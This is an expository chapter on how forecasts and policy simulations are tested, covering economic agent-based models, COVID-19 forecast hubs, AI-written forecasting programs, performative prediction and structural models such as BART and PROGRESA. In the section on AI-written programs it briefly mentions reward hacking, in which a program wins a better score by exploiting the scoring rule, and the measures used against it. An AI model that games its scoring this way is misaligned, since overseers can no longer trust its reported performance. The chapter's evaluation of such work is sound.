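Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, instead tested how little a simulation needs. His model, DEPLOYERS, has about 2,000 workers, and its agents do not forecast. Its inputs are one input-output table with 64 industries, the size of the labour force and the normal rate of unemployment. Workers start firms where they see unmet demand, and firms close when their wealth falls below zero. The simulation runs for 20 to 25 simulated years until it reproduces the table, and then for 12 more months without support. The growth trend over those months is the forecast for the following year.

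Jaraiz forecast Austrian growth for each year from 2011 to 2019, averaging 12 runs. The average absolute error was 1.22 percentage points, compared with 0.79 for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He then excluded 2012 to 2015 as years affected by the euro crisis. The error for the remaining five years was 0.42 points, which he describes as comparable to that of the best professional forecasters.

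The four years Jaraiz removed had the slowest growth. The model forecast growth of roughly 2.5 to 3.2 percent in each of them, when the economy hardly grew, and missed by 2.2 points on average. A model that always forecasts healthy growth will look accurate once the bad years are removed. On the growth rates that Jaraiz lists beside the institutions' forecasts, a constant forecast of 2 percent would have missed by an average of 0.84 points over the nine years, well below the simulation's 1.22. In the five good years, the constant forecast would have missed by 0.40 points. Jaraiz puts that error at 0.54, using a slightly different series for actual growth, so it is unclear whether the simulation or the constant forecast was more accurate in those years.

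He argues that the simulation forecasts the growth that an economy's production network could sustain without shocks, and that the gap between this forecast and actual growth measures the damage from the crisis. A test that removes every year in which growth fell short of the forecast cannot check this claim, because any forecast that is too high then counts as evidence of a shock.

The forecasts for Germany were too high in all nine years, by 3.7 points on average, and reached 6.4 percent for 2019, when the economy grew by about 1 percent. Jaraiz attributes this to German dependence on exports. When he simulated Germany together with three trading partners, the average error fell only from 3.68 to 3.66 points, but the simulated countries did not yet trade with one another dynamically. For France, the model forecast growth of 11.7 percent for 2017 and a contraction of 9.9 percent for 2018,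 against actual growth of 2.4 and 1.8 percent. The forecasts for Sweden were more accurate, with an average error of 1.27 points over nine years.

Jaraiz also stresses that his model and the Austrian one both forecast well while sharing little except input-output data, and he concludes that the input-output table is the main source of their accuracy. But the AR(1) matched the Austrian model on GDP without any such table. The steadiness of Austrian growth better explains why the two simulations agree.

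The simulation also came close to Austria's real share of firms with fewer than ten employees, at 87.6 percent against 87.4 percent, although Jaraiz had not calibrated the model to that share. But the simulated share for Germany was almost the same, 88.3 percent, while the real one is 82.0 percent. The match for Austria may therefore reflect the model's small scale more than Austrian industry.

The delay in publication also affects his table-only forecasts, because he forecast each year from the previous year's table, which a forecaster working at the time would not yet have had.

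### Agents driven by language models

Some researchers now replace the hand-written rules with a language model. In EconAgent, a simulation published by Nian Li and colleagues in 2023, a prompt describes a person's job, savings and the prices she faces, and the language model sets how much she works and spends that month. Li and colleagues judged the simulation mainly by whether it produced plausible inflation and unemployment and familiar relations between them. Critics of earlier agent-based models pointed out that many different simulations can pass a test of that kind.

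Forecasting real GDP would be a harder test, but past data cannot provide a fair one because, as with pretrained models of inflation, the language model's training text may describe what happened. A simulated Austrian household that cuts its spending in 2012 may do so because that text covered the euro crisis. The simplest remedy is to score forecasts only for quarters after the training data end.

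Language models would not settle the argument about free rules, because the analyst still chooses the model, the wording of the prompt and the information each agent receives, and any of these could change the result. Cost also limits the scale: one decision per person per quarter in the Austrian model, over 12 quarters and 500 runs, would take about 53 billion language model calls.

### Simulating a lockdown

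Poledna and colleagues published one forecast before the outcome was known, an April 2020 estimate of what Austria's first lockdown would do to its economy. In the model, they reduced activity in each industry according to new unemployment claims, lowered exports and imports in line with an outside forecast, and added the government's short-time work scheme, which paid firms to keep staff at up to 90 percent of their previous net pay. They assumed that about 65 percent of companies would use the scheme.

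Simulated GDP fell by slightly more than 6 percent in 2020, compared with an actual fall of 6.6 percent. This is impressive for a forecast made in the first weeks of the pandemic, but the scenario ended the shutdown in mid-May and left out the new restrictions Austria imposed that autumn. The model may therefore have exaggerated the damage from the first lockdown, and leaving out the second may have hidden the error. For 2021 the model forecast growth of a little over 2.5 percent, close to what Austrian institutes expected, but actual growth was about 4.6 percent.

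Jaraiz simulated the same period afterwards, using the real sequence of restrictions. In his model, GDP fell by 4.6 percent in the first year and grew by 13.5 percent in the second, because simulated firms rushed to fill every gap in demand. The two models represented the links between industries in the same way, but their different rules for how firms recover led to very different second-year results.

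A finance minister would also want to know how many jobs the short-time work scheme saved. Either simulation can rerun the year without the scheme, but the result depends on the rule for how many workers a simulated firm dismisses when its sales collapse and it receives no wage subsidy. Firms in Austria had the subsidy in 2020, so the recorded fall in GDP cannot show whether that rule is right.

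## COVID-19: short-term forecasts and policy scenarios

Poledna and colleagues estimated the effect of a lockdown on an economy, while epidemiologists had to estimate its effect on the epidemic. In 2020 governments gave them two jobs. One was to forecast deaths and hospital admissions over the next four weeks, so that hospitals could arrange staff and equipment. The other was to project what would follow over many months from a policy such as closing schools. Researchers can check a forecast once the four weeks have passed, but a projection is much harder to check. If a government closes schools, nobody can observe the epidemic that would have happened with schools open.

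### The US Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the Reich Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) opened the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, universities, companies and individuals sent it forecasts in a common format. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models that had forecast deaths in at least 60 percent of the 79 weeks between late April 2020 and late October 2021. The teams submitted their forecasts before the deaths occurred, as in the live part of the VIEWS contest.

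Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles. A quantile is a number that the outcome has a stated probability of staying below, and pairs of quantiles form intervals. The 25 and 75 percent quantiles, for example, enclose the middle half of the probability. If an interval from *l* to *u* should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α, its score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

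A forecaster pays for the width of the interval and pays extra if the outcome falls outside it. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines *K* such intervals with the error of the median forecast *m*:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\Big(\tfrac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\Big).$$

With many intervals, the weighted interval score comes close to the continuous ranked probability score used in the VIEWS contest, and lower is again better. Suppose two teams expect 50 deaths in a state. One gives a 50 percent interval of 40 to 60, and the other a more cautious 30 to 70. If 55 people die, the confident team wins on this single interval, with a score of 5.0 against 8.3. If 70 die, the cautious team wins, with 13.3 against 16.7.

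The hub's baseline model predicted that weekly deaths would stay at the previous week's number, with a spread based on past weekly changes. Cramer and colleagues divided each model's score by the baseline's, adjusting for some teams having forecast harder weeks and places than others. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Method | WIS relative to the baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
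|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combines all eligible models | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Mechanistic | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | Mechanistic | 0.64 | 86% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Neural network | 0.75 | 84% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Autoregression | 0.78 | 77% |
| Baseline | Last week's deaths | 1.00 | 88% |
| UMich-RidgeTfReg | Ridge regression | 1.18 | 63% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Mechanistic | 1.37 | 31% |

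A mechanistic model describes how the disease spreads. The usual version divides the population *N* into people who can still catch the virus (*S*), people who are infectious (*I*) and people who have recovered. It calculates the day's new infections as β*SI*/*N*, where β measures how readily people infect one another, and deaths as a share of infections some weeks earlier. It tracks totals, whereas an agent-based model simulates individuals. A statistical model, such as an autoregression, extends patterns in recorded cases and deaths without modelling how the disease spreads.

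Both kinds of model appeared among the best performers and among the worst. Extra data did not guarantee accuracy either, since three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, a review by Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) of ten seasons of American influenza forecasts, found no type of model that was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones in the earlier seasons, when teams forecast visits for flu-like illness, but not consistently in the later seasons, when they forecast hospital admissions. The short horizon is one likely reason that no type is consistently best. Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two or three weeks have already caught it, so a model can forecast deaths from recent cases without representing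 what makes the virus spread.

Overall, 18 of the 28 models beat the baseline. At one week 11 models beat it, and at four weeks 19 did, because the baseline's assumption that nothing changes gets worse with time. All the models' errors also grew, and four-week forecasts had about 76 percent more error than one-week forecasts. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had errors about three to four times as large at 20 weeks as at one week.

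### Why the ensemble was the most reliable

The hub combined the models by averaging their forecasts at each quantile until late July 2020, when it switched to the median. The median is less sensitive to extreme forecasts than the average. If five models forecast 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 6,000 deaths, the average is 1,960 and the median is 1,000.

The ensemble was the only model that beat the baseline in every location, and the only one that ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts. Yet it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. An identity for the average *f̄* of *M* forecasts helps to explain how both can be true:

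$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the models' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts. Suppose two models forecast 80 and 120 deaths, and 90 people die. Their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. Both forecasts are 20 from their mean of 100, so the spread is 20 squared, or 400, and the ensemble forecast of 100 has a squared error of 100. The ensemble did no better than the first model, but nobody knew beforehand which model would be more accurate. The identity is exact only for averages and squared errors, but the hub's medians work in a similar way.

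Averaging helped little in the Fragile Families Challenge because the entries hardly differed. The hub's models differed more, but at turning points they tended to make the same mistake, forecasting too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Averaging could not cancel these shared errors. During some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained the outcome less than 80 percent of the time. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*, which combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups, reported that the accuracy of flu forecasts had again declined when admissions changed rapidly.

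Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, recombined forecasts that teams had made for five European countries between March 2021 and March 2022 into new ensembles. Performance improved most when an ensemble grew from two models to four, and nearly all ensembles of four or more beat a no-change baseline. Mixing mechanistic and statistical models gave no clear advantage, and neither did keeping only the models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. The latter finding agrees with the American results, in which the ranking of individual models changed so much between weeks and places that a good score one month was a poor guide to the next.

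How much an ensemble improves on individual models depends on the epidemic. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that the ensemble's average score was 58 percent better than the average of the individual models for influenza, but about 2 percent worse for COVID-19. COVID-19 admissions changed slowly that winter and the individual models were already accurate, so combining them could add little.

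### Forecasting programs written by AI

The hub gives developers of AI systems a clear target, because its forecasts, scores and outcomes are public. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a system at Google called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which writes forecasting programs as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of the task, the data, the scoring rule and sometimes a research idea, such as a summary of another team's method. It writes a program.
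2. The system runs the program in an isolated environment and scores its forecasts for recent weeks.
3. It chooses one of the programs written so far for revision. Each program's priority is its rank by score plus a bonus that shrinks as the system revises it or its descendants, so the search does not keep polishing one idea.
4. The language model rewrites the chosen program and the cycle starts again. Improvement usually levels off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

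ERA automates much of what the labour ministry's data scientist did, including choosing the features and the form of the model. Aygün and colleagues tested it on COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 American states and territories in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA selected the program that had done best over the preceding six weeks. Its average WIS was 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble, an improvement of 11 percent.

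In a further experiment, the system imitated other teams' models, combined pairs of them and tried ideas from other AI research tools. Fourteen of the resulting strategies beat the hub ensemble, and ten of those were combinations. However, the test covered only three forecast dates, and forecasts for 52 places on the same date share many of their errors.

The main comparison had a more serious problem. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, and ERA worked from data as they stood in May 2025, after the corrections. The hub's teams had only the preliminary figures. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time later changed:

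| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS relative to the hub ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5 to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10 to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA had no advantage where the figures were barely revised and a large one where they were revised most. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of place and week accounted for a fifth of the total gain. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the gain. The evidence for leakage is strong, but the table cannot show exactly how much it contributed, because weeks with large revisions may also differ in other ways, such as falling in the holiday season. Rerunning ERA on the data as they stood at each forecast date would settle the question.

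During the 2025–26 season, a revised version of the system submitted forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) before the outcomes were known. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026) that the system consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hubs' ensembles, and Bracher and Funk note that it topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. These results are much better evidence that AI can write forecasting programs as good as those of expert teams. They do not confirm the earlier figure of 11 percent, because the new version combined many programs, while the old one selected a single program.

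Martinson and colleagues found that scoring the live system's programs on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program gets a better score by exploiting the scoring rule. They also used an automated judge to check that programs stayed faithful to the scientific theories they were supposed to implement.

### Imperial College's simulated epidemic

None of these programs had to forecast what would happen if schools closed. In March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London addressed that question in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020). They adapted an agent-based simulation they had built for pandemic influenza and applied it to Great Britain and the United States.

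Each simulated person has an age, a household and a home on a map of population density. The modellers assigned people to schools and workplaces using data on class sizes and commuting distances. They set the contact rates so that about a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere. The epidemic then develops through the following rules:

1. An infectious person may infect others at home, at school or work, and in the wider community. At the start, each case infects 2.4 others on average. This is the basic reproduction number.
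2. Symptoms appear after about five days. Two thirds of infected people notice them clearly enough to isolate, and people with symptoms are 50 percent more infectious than those without.
3. The chance of needing a hospital bed or dying rises with age. Overall, 0.9 percent of infected people die.
4. A policy changes the contact rates. Closing schools removes contacts there, but raises contacts in pupils' homes by 50 percent and contacts in the community by 25 percent.

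Like economic modellers, the team calibrated its simulation, in this case by choosing a starting date that reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March. It had no data on how British families would behave in a lockdown, so the percentages in the last step were assumptions. For Great Britain, the simulation projected the following deaths:

| Policy | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
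| Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing people over 70 | About 250,000 |
| Isolating cases, quarantining households and distancing everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| The same, and closing schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 |

In the last two rows, which cover two years, the government imposes distancing, and school closures if the policy includes them, whenever weekly intensive care admissions pass a threshold. It lifts the restrictions when admissions fall. The thresholds run from 60 to 400 admissions, and the lowest gives the lowest figure in each range. With no measures, the United States would have had 2.2 million deaths.

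The projection of 510,000 deaths depends on few of the simulation's details. The simulated virus infected 81 percent of the population. If 0.9 percent of those infected die, a population of 65 million would have about 470,000 deaths, and a more exact treatment of age accounts for the difference. The projections for suppressing the epidemic depend much more on the rules for how people change their contacts.

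The effect of closing schools also depends on what else the government does. On its own, closing schools prevented only 2 to 4 percent of deaths in the simulation. Added to other measures, it prevented most of the remaining deaths. For example, if the other measures lower the reproduction number to 1.1, then 10,000 new infections grow to about 25,900 per round after ten rounds of transmission. If closing schools lowers the reproduction number further to 0.9, new infections instead fall to about 3,500 per round.

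When Ken Rice, Graeme Ackland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reran the Imperial code later in 2020, adding school closures to the milder package in the second row of the table increased simulated deaths over the whole epidemic. Fewer young people caught the virus in the first wave, so more of them could still catch it and pass it to older people after the restrictions ended. This happens only if the restrictions end before most people have immunity by another route, such as a vaccine.

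Another model gave a result in the same direction for Britain. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* fitted a mathematical model to the epidemics of 74 countries from 2020 to 2022 and reran each one with schools open. The projected effect of closures on deaths ranged from a 73 percent reduction in Thailand to a 7 percent increase in the United Kingdom. Closures were also projected to lower peak pressure on hospitals in 72 of the 74 countries.

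### How far the projections moved

When Ferguson and colleagues varied the basic reproduction number from 2.0 to 2.6, projected British deaths with no measures ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. Under the strictest package, they ranged from 5,600 to 48,000 when the intensive care threshold for triggering measures also varied. Relative to their size, the projections were therefore least certain for the policies a government was most likely to adopt.

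Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, examined the released version of the simulation more systematically and found that its results were most sensitive to 19 of its 940 input parameters. The simulation magnified uncertainty in these parameters up to threefold, so a relative uncertainty of 20 percent in the inputs could become about 60 percent in projected deaths. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), half of the overall variation came from three parameters: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before an infected person isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

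Exponential growth makes this kind of magnification hard to avoid. If each round of transmission takes 6.5 days, 60 days contain about nine rounds. Raising the reproduction number from 2.4 to 2.6, an increase of 8 percent, then roughly doubles the number of new infections in the ninth round.

The isolation delay and the effectiveness of distancing describe how people respond to a policy, so biological research could not have determined them before the policy began. Edeling and colleagues also found that the simulation fitted observed data poorly and had a substantial bias. They therefore consider it insufficient to vary only the parameters, because the model's structure and the choice of scenario also add uncertainty.

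More than 40,000 people had died of COVID-19 in Britain by the end of the summer of 2020, above the highest two-year total in the last row of the table. The difference could be due to a flaw in the model or to a mismatch between the simulated scenario and what happened. Britain imposed its restrictions at a different point in the epidemic than in the simulation, and the virus may have been spreading faster than the central assumption, a reproduction number of 2.4.

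### How to score a scenario

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which opened in December 2020, tried to separate policy scenarios from short-term forecasts. Several teams projected the epidemic months ahead under the same set of scenarios. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, each scenario usually combined two influences on the epidemic, such as vaccine uptake and the arrival of a new variant. By the time of the report, the hub had completed 16 rounds of projections, 11 of which included vaccination.

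A round might cross high or low vaccination with a mild or severe variant, which gives four scenarios. At most one of them can come close to what happens. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, therefore judged the assumptions before the projections:

1. They compared each scenario's assumptions with the vaccination rates and variants that followed.
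2. They kept the scenarios and weeks for which the assumptions were close to reality, and stopped when a variant that nobody had anticipated took over.
3. They scored the remaining projections as if they were ordinary forecasts.

The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unexpected variant arrived. During those weeks, an ensemble of the models was consistently more reliable than any single model, and its projection intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should have. After the variant arrived, the accuracy of the projections depended on chance.

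This ensemble averaged the probabilities the models assigned to each outcome, a method called a linear opinion pool. If one model projects 100 to 200 deaths and another projects 800 to 900, averaging their quantiles gives 450 to 550, a range to which neither model gives much probability. Pooling their probabilities keeps both ranges. The method suits long projections because it is useful for planners to see when models disagree widely.

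Poledna and colleagues did something similar when they gave their simulated economy the actual path of exports. Both tests measure whether a model is right once its conditions hold, but not whether it is right about the difference between conditions, which a health ministry wants to know. Suppose two models both project 10,000 deaths with a vaccination campaign, the campaign goes ahead and 10,000 people die. Both get a perfect score, even if one projected 12,000 deaths without the campaign and the other 30,000. Analysts also have to judge which scenarios were close enough to reality, and they do so after the outcome is known.

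### When a forecast changes the outcome

A published projection can also alter the epidemic, because people who read that deaths will rise may stay at home and a government may close schools. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for forecasts that influence what they forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that this influence made reliable economic forecasting impossible.

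If ŷ is the published forecast, the outcome is a response function of it:

$$y = R(\hat y).$$

A forecast ŷ comes true if it equals *R*(ŷ), the outcome once that forecast is made. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast exists if the outcome lies between fixed limits and *R* is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome cannot be below the lowest possible forecast or above the highest, so the two must be equal at some forecast within the limits.

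Suppose a city would have 1,000 deaths next month if nobody published a forecast. For every 100 deaths in a published forecast, people become careful enough to prevent 60:

$$R(\hat y) = 1000 - 0.6\,\hat y.$$

In a hypothetical epidemic, 1,000 people would die without a forecast, and publishing one prevents 0.6 deaths for every death it predicts. If an epidemiologist forecasts 1,000 deaths, 400 people die, and newspapers call the forecast a failure. A forecast of 625 deaths (1,000/1.6) would be perfectly accurate, but 225 more people would die.

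If the months were otherwise alike, a modeller could try to find this number by using each month's outcome as the next month's forecast. The forecasts would run 1,000, 400, 760, 544, 674 and 596, and eventually settle at 625. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which holds when the data react weakly enough to the model, relative to properties of the error measure. In the example, each additional forecast death must reduce actual deaths by less than one. If it reduced them by 1.2, the forecasts would swing between 1,000 deaths and none.

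Machine learning replaces the single forecast with a model whose parameters are θ, and the response function with a distribution map *D*(θ), the data that appear once people are using the model. The relevant error is the performative risk, the model's error on the data that it produces itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split it into two parts, where φ is the model currently in use:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

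A forecaster can lower the first part by fitting existing data better, and the second by pushing people towards outcomes that are easier to forecast. Suppose the city's current forecast is 400, which leads to 760 deaths. Judged on those data, a new forecast of 760 has no error and one of 625 is wrong by 135. Once published, however, the forecast of 760 leads to 544 deaths, an error of 216, while the forecast of 625 leads to 625 deaths. A test on past data would therefore have picked the forecast that is less accurate after publication.

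A forecast can also prove accurate after publication and still lead to a bad outcome. If people get vaccinated only when they expect most others to, publishing a forecast of 30 percent uptake could produce 30 percent, and publishing 80 percent could produce 80. Both forecasts would be perfectly accurate, but a health ministry would much prefer the second outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always efficiently find predictions whose stated probabilities match the outcomes they lead to, but points out that these predictions are not always desirable. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy a potentially "paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions.

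This weakens a test more when people have time to react. A warning published today can hardly affect deaths over the next two weeks, so the problem barely affects the Forecast Hub's shortest forecasts, but it begins to matter at four weeks. Cramer and colleagues note that the hub asked teams to allow for all possible changes in policy and behaviour, but that most teams assumed a particular course. If the public reacts to the ensemble forecast that the CDC publishes, the outcome changes for every model, and a model that was right about what would have happened without that reaction scores worse.

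The Imperial projection of 510,000 deaths explicitly assumed that nobody would react to the epidemic. Britain announced school closures two days after the team published it and a lockdown five days after that. Alarming reports from Italian hospitals arrived in the same weeks, so nobody can say how much of the response was due to the simulation. Far fewer people died, but this is not evidence that the projection was wrong. Scoring it against actual deaths in a forecasting contest would still have ranked it below a model that simply assumed a lockdown.

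## Policies not yet tried: a new railway and a new school grant

People react to new policies, as they did to the published forecast in the COVID-19 example. Records from before a policy began contain no examples of that reaction, so a government choosing between policies needs a forecast that past data cannot test directly. Economists worked on this problem long before machine learning, and researchers have checked a few of their forecasts against what happened after the policy began.

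### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the large econometric models that governments used to compare policies. He argued that a regression's coefficients summarise choices people make in response to the policy in force, so the coefficients change when the policy does. Lucas accepted that such models could forecast well in the short term, but he objected to using them to predict the effects of a different policy.

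An invented country shows how a good model can fail in this way. Firms and workers there agree wages a year in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheap and firms hire more. Unemployment *u* depends on inflation π and expected inflation πᵉ:

$$u = 6 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e).$$

For twenty years the central bank aims for 2 percent inflation. Actual inflation varies unpredictably between 0 and 4 percent, so people always expect 2. An economist who has no data on expectations regresses unemployment on inflation and gets

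$$u = 7 - 0.5\,\pi.$$

This regression fits almost perfectly, and equally well on holdout years. The government infers that 6 percent inflation would cut unemployment to 4 percent, and tells the central bank to aim for that inflation rate.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Regression's forecast of unemployment | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of the old policy | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
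| First year of the new policy | 6 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second year | 6 | 4 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Third year | 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The forecast is right for a year, until people learn to expect higher inflation. After that, inflation is three times as high as before and no fewer people are out of work.

Holdout data from the old policy could not have revealed the problem, because the two equations give identical forecasts as long as people expect 2 percent inflation. A more flexible model would not have helped either. A decision tree trained on the same twenty years would forecast 5 percent unemployment, the level at the highest inflation in its data.

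A structural model of this country would estimate the parameters that stayed fixed, the 6 and the 0.5. This requires a theory of what people expect, which the old data cannot confirm. The critique also does not establish how far coefficients will move in a particular case. Keynesian economists questioned whether the critique could explain why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s, and tested whether people's behaviour had shifted with policy.

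### Forecasting a railway from car and bus trips

In the early 1970s the San Francisco Bay Area was about to open BART, an electric rail system. Planners usually forecast travel with gravity models, which estimate the flow between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that such models were of little use for forecasting travel on a new kind of transport. He proposed modelling each traveller's choice instead, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the method.

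His multinomial logit model gives each way of travelling a score *V*, based on its cost, its travel time and the traveller's circumstances. The probability that the traveller chooses option *i* is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

With two options, the logit choice model is the logistic regression used in the civil war studies. It can forecast demand for a railway nobody has used because it treats the railway as a new combination of minutes, money and walking, and data on car and bus trips show how much people dislike each of these.

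*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) describes a version estimated on 771 Bay Area workers before BART opened. Each extra minute of riding on public transport lowered an option's score by 0.0259, and each extra minute of walking by 0.0689. Ten more minutes of walking a day therefore halved the odds of choosing an option.

Suppose a commuter's score is 0 for driving and −1 for the bus, which gives her a 73 percent chance of driving and a 27 percent chance of taking the bus. Compared with the bus, a new train would save her 20 minutes of riding, which adds 0.52 to the score, but require five more minutes of walking, which subtracts 0.34. The train's score is therefore −0.82, and the model forecasts 55 percent for driving, 20 percent for the bus and 24 percent for the train.

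Driving remains 2.7 times as likely as the bus, because the ratio between the probabilities of two options in a logit model never depends on the other options available. This property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, lets the modeller add an option, but it is a strong assumption. A train that resembles a bus would probably draw most of its passengers from buses, but the model predicts that it would draw the same proportion of car users as of bus users.

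The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden reports that his group forecast 6.3 percent and that the observed share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART had also expected 258,500 total riders in 1975, about twice the actual 131,400.

Train's paper gives reason to doubt the agreement between 6.3 and 6.2 percent, which has become a standard example of a successful structural forecast. The paper compares forecast and observed shares twice. The first comparison includes every way of getting to work, while the second removes walking to a BART station as an option and drops the four people who did it. McFadden's published figures match the second comparison exactly.

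| Journey to work | Forecast, all options (%) | Observed (%) | Forecast, without walking to BART (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With all options included, the forecast for BART was nearly twice the observed share. It was still closer than the official forecast, with an error of 5.5 percentage points against about 8. Almost all of the error came from the option of walking to stations, which the model predicted 7.5 percent of commuters would use, when only 0.6 percent did. Train could justify leaving this option out on statistical grounds, because the logit formula gives consistent forecasts for the remaining options. But he chose which option to drop after seeing the outcome, which a planner in 1972 could not have done. The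 sample was also small, with about 43 BART users among some 635 people, so sampling error alone was about one percentage point, and a match within 0.1 points was partly luck.

Train tested several explanations for the error. Two models that relaxed the independence assumption still overpredicted public transport use by 35 and 22 percent, compared with 37 percent for the logit, so the assumption was at most part of the problem. The simulated transport network also gave walking times to buses that were too short. When he re-estimated the model on data from after BART opened, he found that people were significantly less willing to walk to BART than its measured attributes implied, which data on buses could not have revealed.

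McFadden acknowledged that his group had been right partly "for the wrong reasons", since it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses. The BART case is evidence that modelling individual choices improves on the official method, but it is much weaker evidence that such a model can forecast the use of a new railway to within a fraction of a percentage point.

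### A school grant forecast from families without one

A randomised trial allows a much better test, because it measures the effect the model is supposed to forecast. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The government randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the programme or serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, used this trial to test a structural model they had estimated without any data from families receiving the grant.

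The direct price of school attendance did not vary between families, so the data contained nothing resembling a grant. But children could work, and their wages varied. Suppose a child either works or studies, the family has other income *y*, the child could earn *w*, and the grant is *s*. The family has *y* + *s* to spend if the child studies and *y* + *w* if the child works. A family without a grant, with income *y* + *s* and a child who could earn *w* − *s*, would have the same two amounts to spend.

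For example, a family with an income of 1,000 pesos a month, a possible child wage of 400 and a grant of 150 has the same choice as a family without a grant whose income is 1,150 and whose child could earn 250. The modeller can look at how families of the second kind behave. This works only if parents treat a peso of grant money like a peso of wages.

The full model, set out in the working paper *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003), is more complicated because children can also stay at home and parents plan ahead. Each year a couple decides whether to have another child, and whether each existing child will study, work or stay at home. They weigh consumption now against the future value of educated children. The computer solves the problem backwards from the end of the couple's life. The researchers estimated the parameters using data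 from the control villages, and from the other villages before the grants began. They then added the grant to each family's budget.

Among children aged 12 to 15 in villages with the grant, the model's forecast attendance rates were within one percentage point of those observed in the trial, at about 75 percent for girls and 77 percent for boys. The group contained only 223 girls and 262 boys, so sampling error would usually make even a perfect model miss by more than that.

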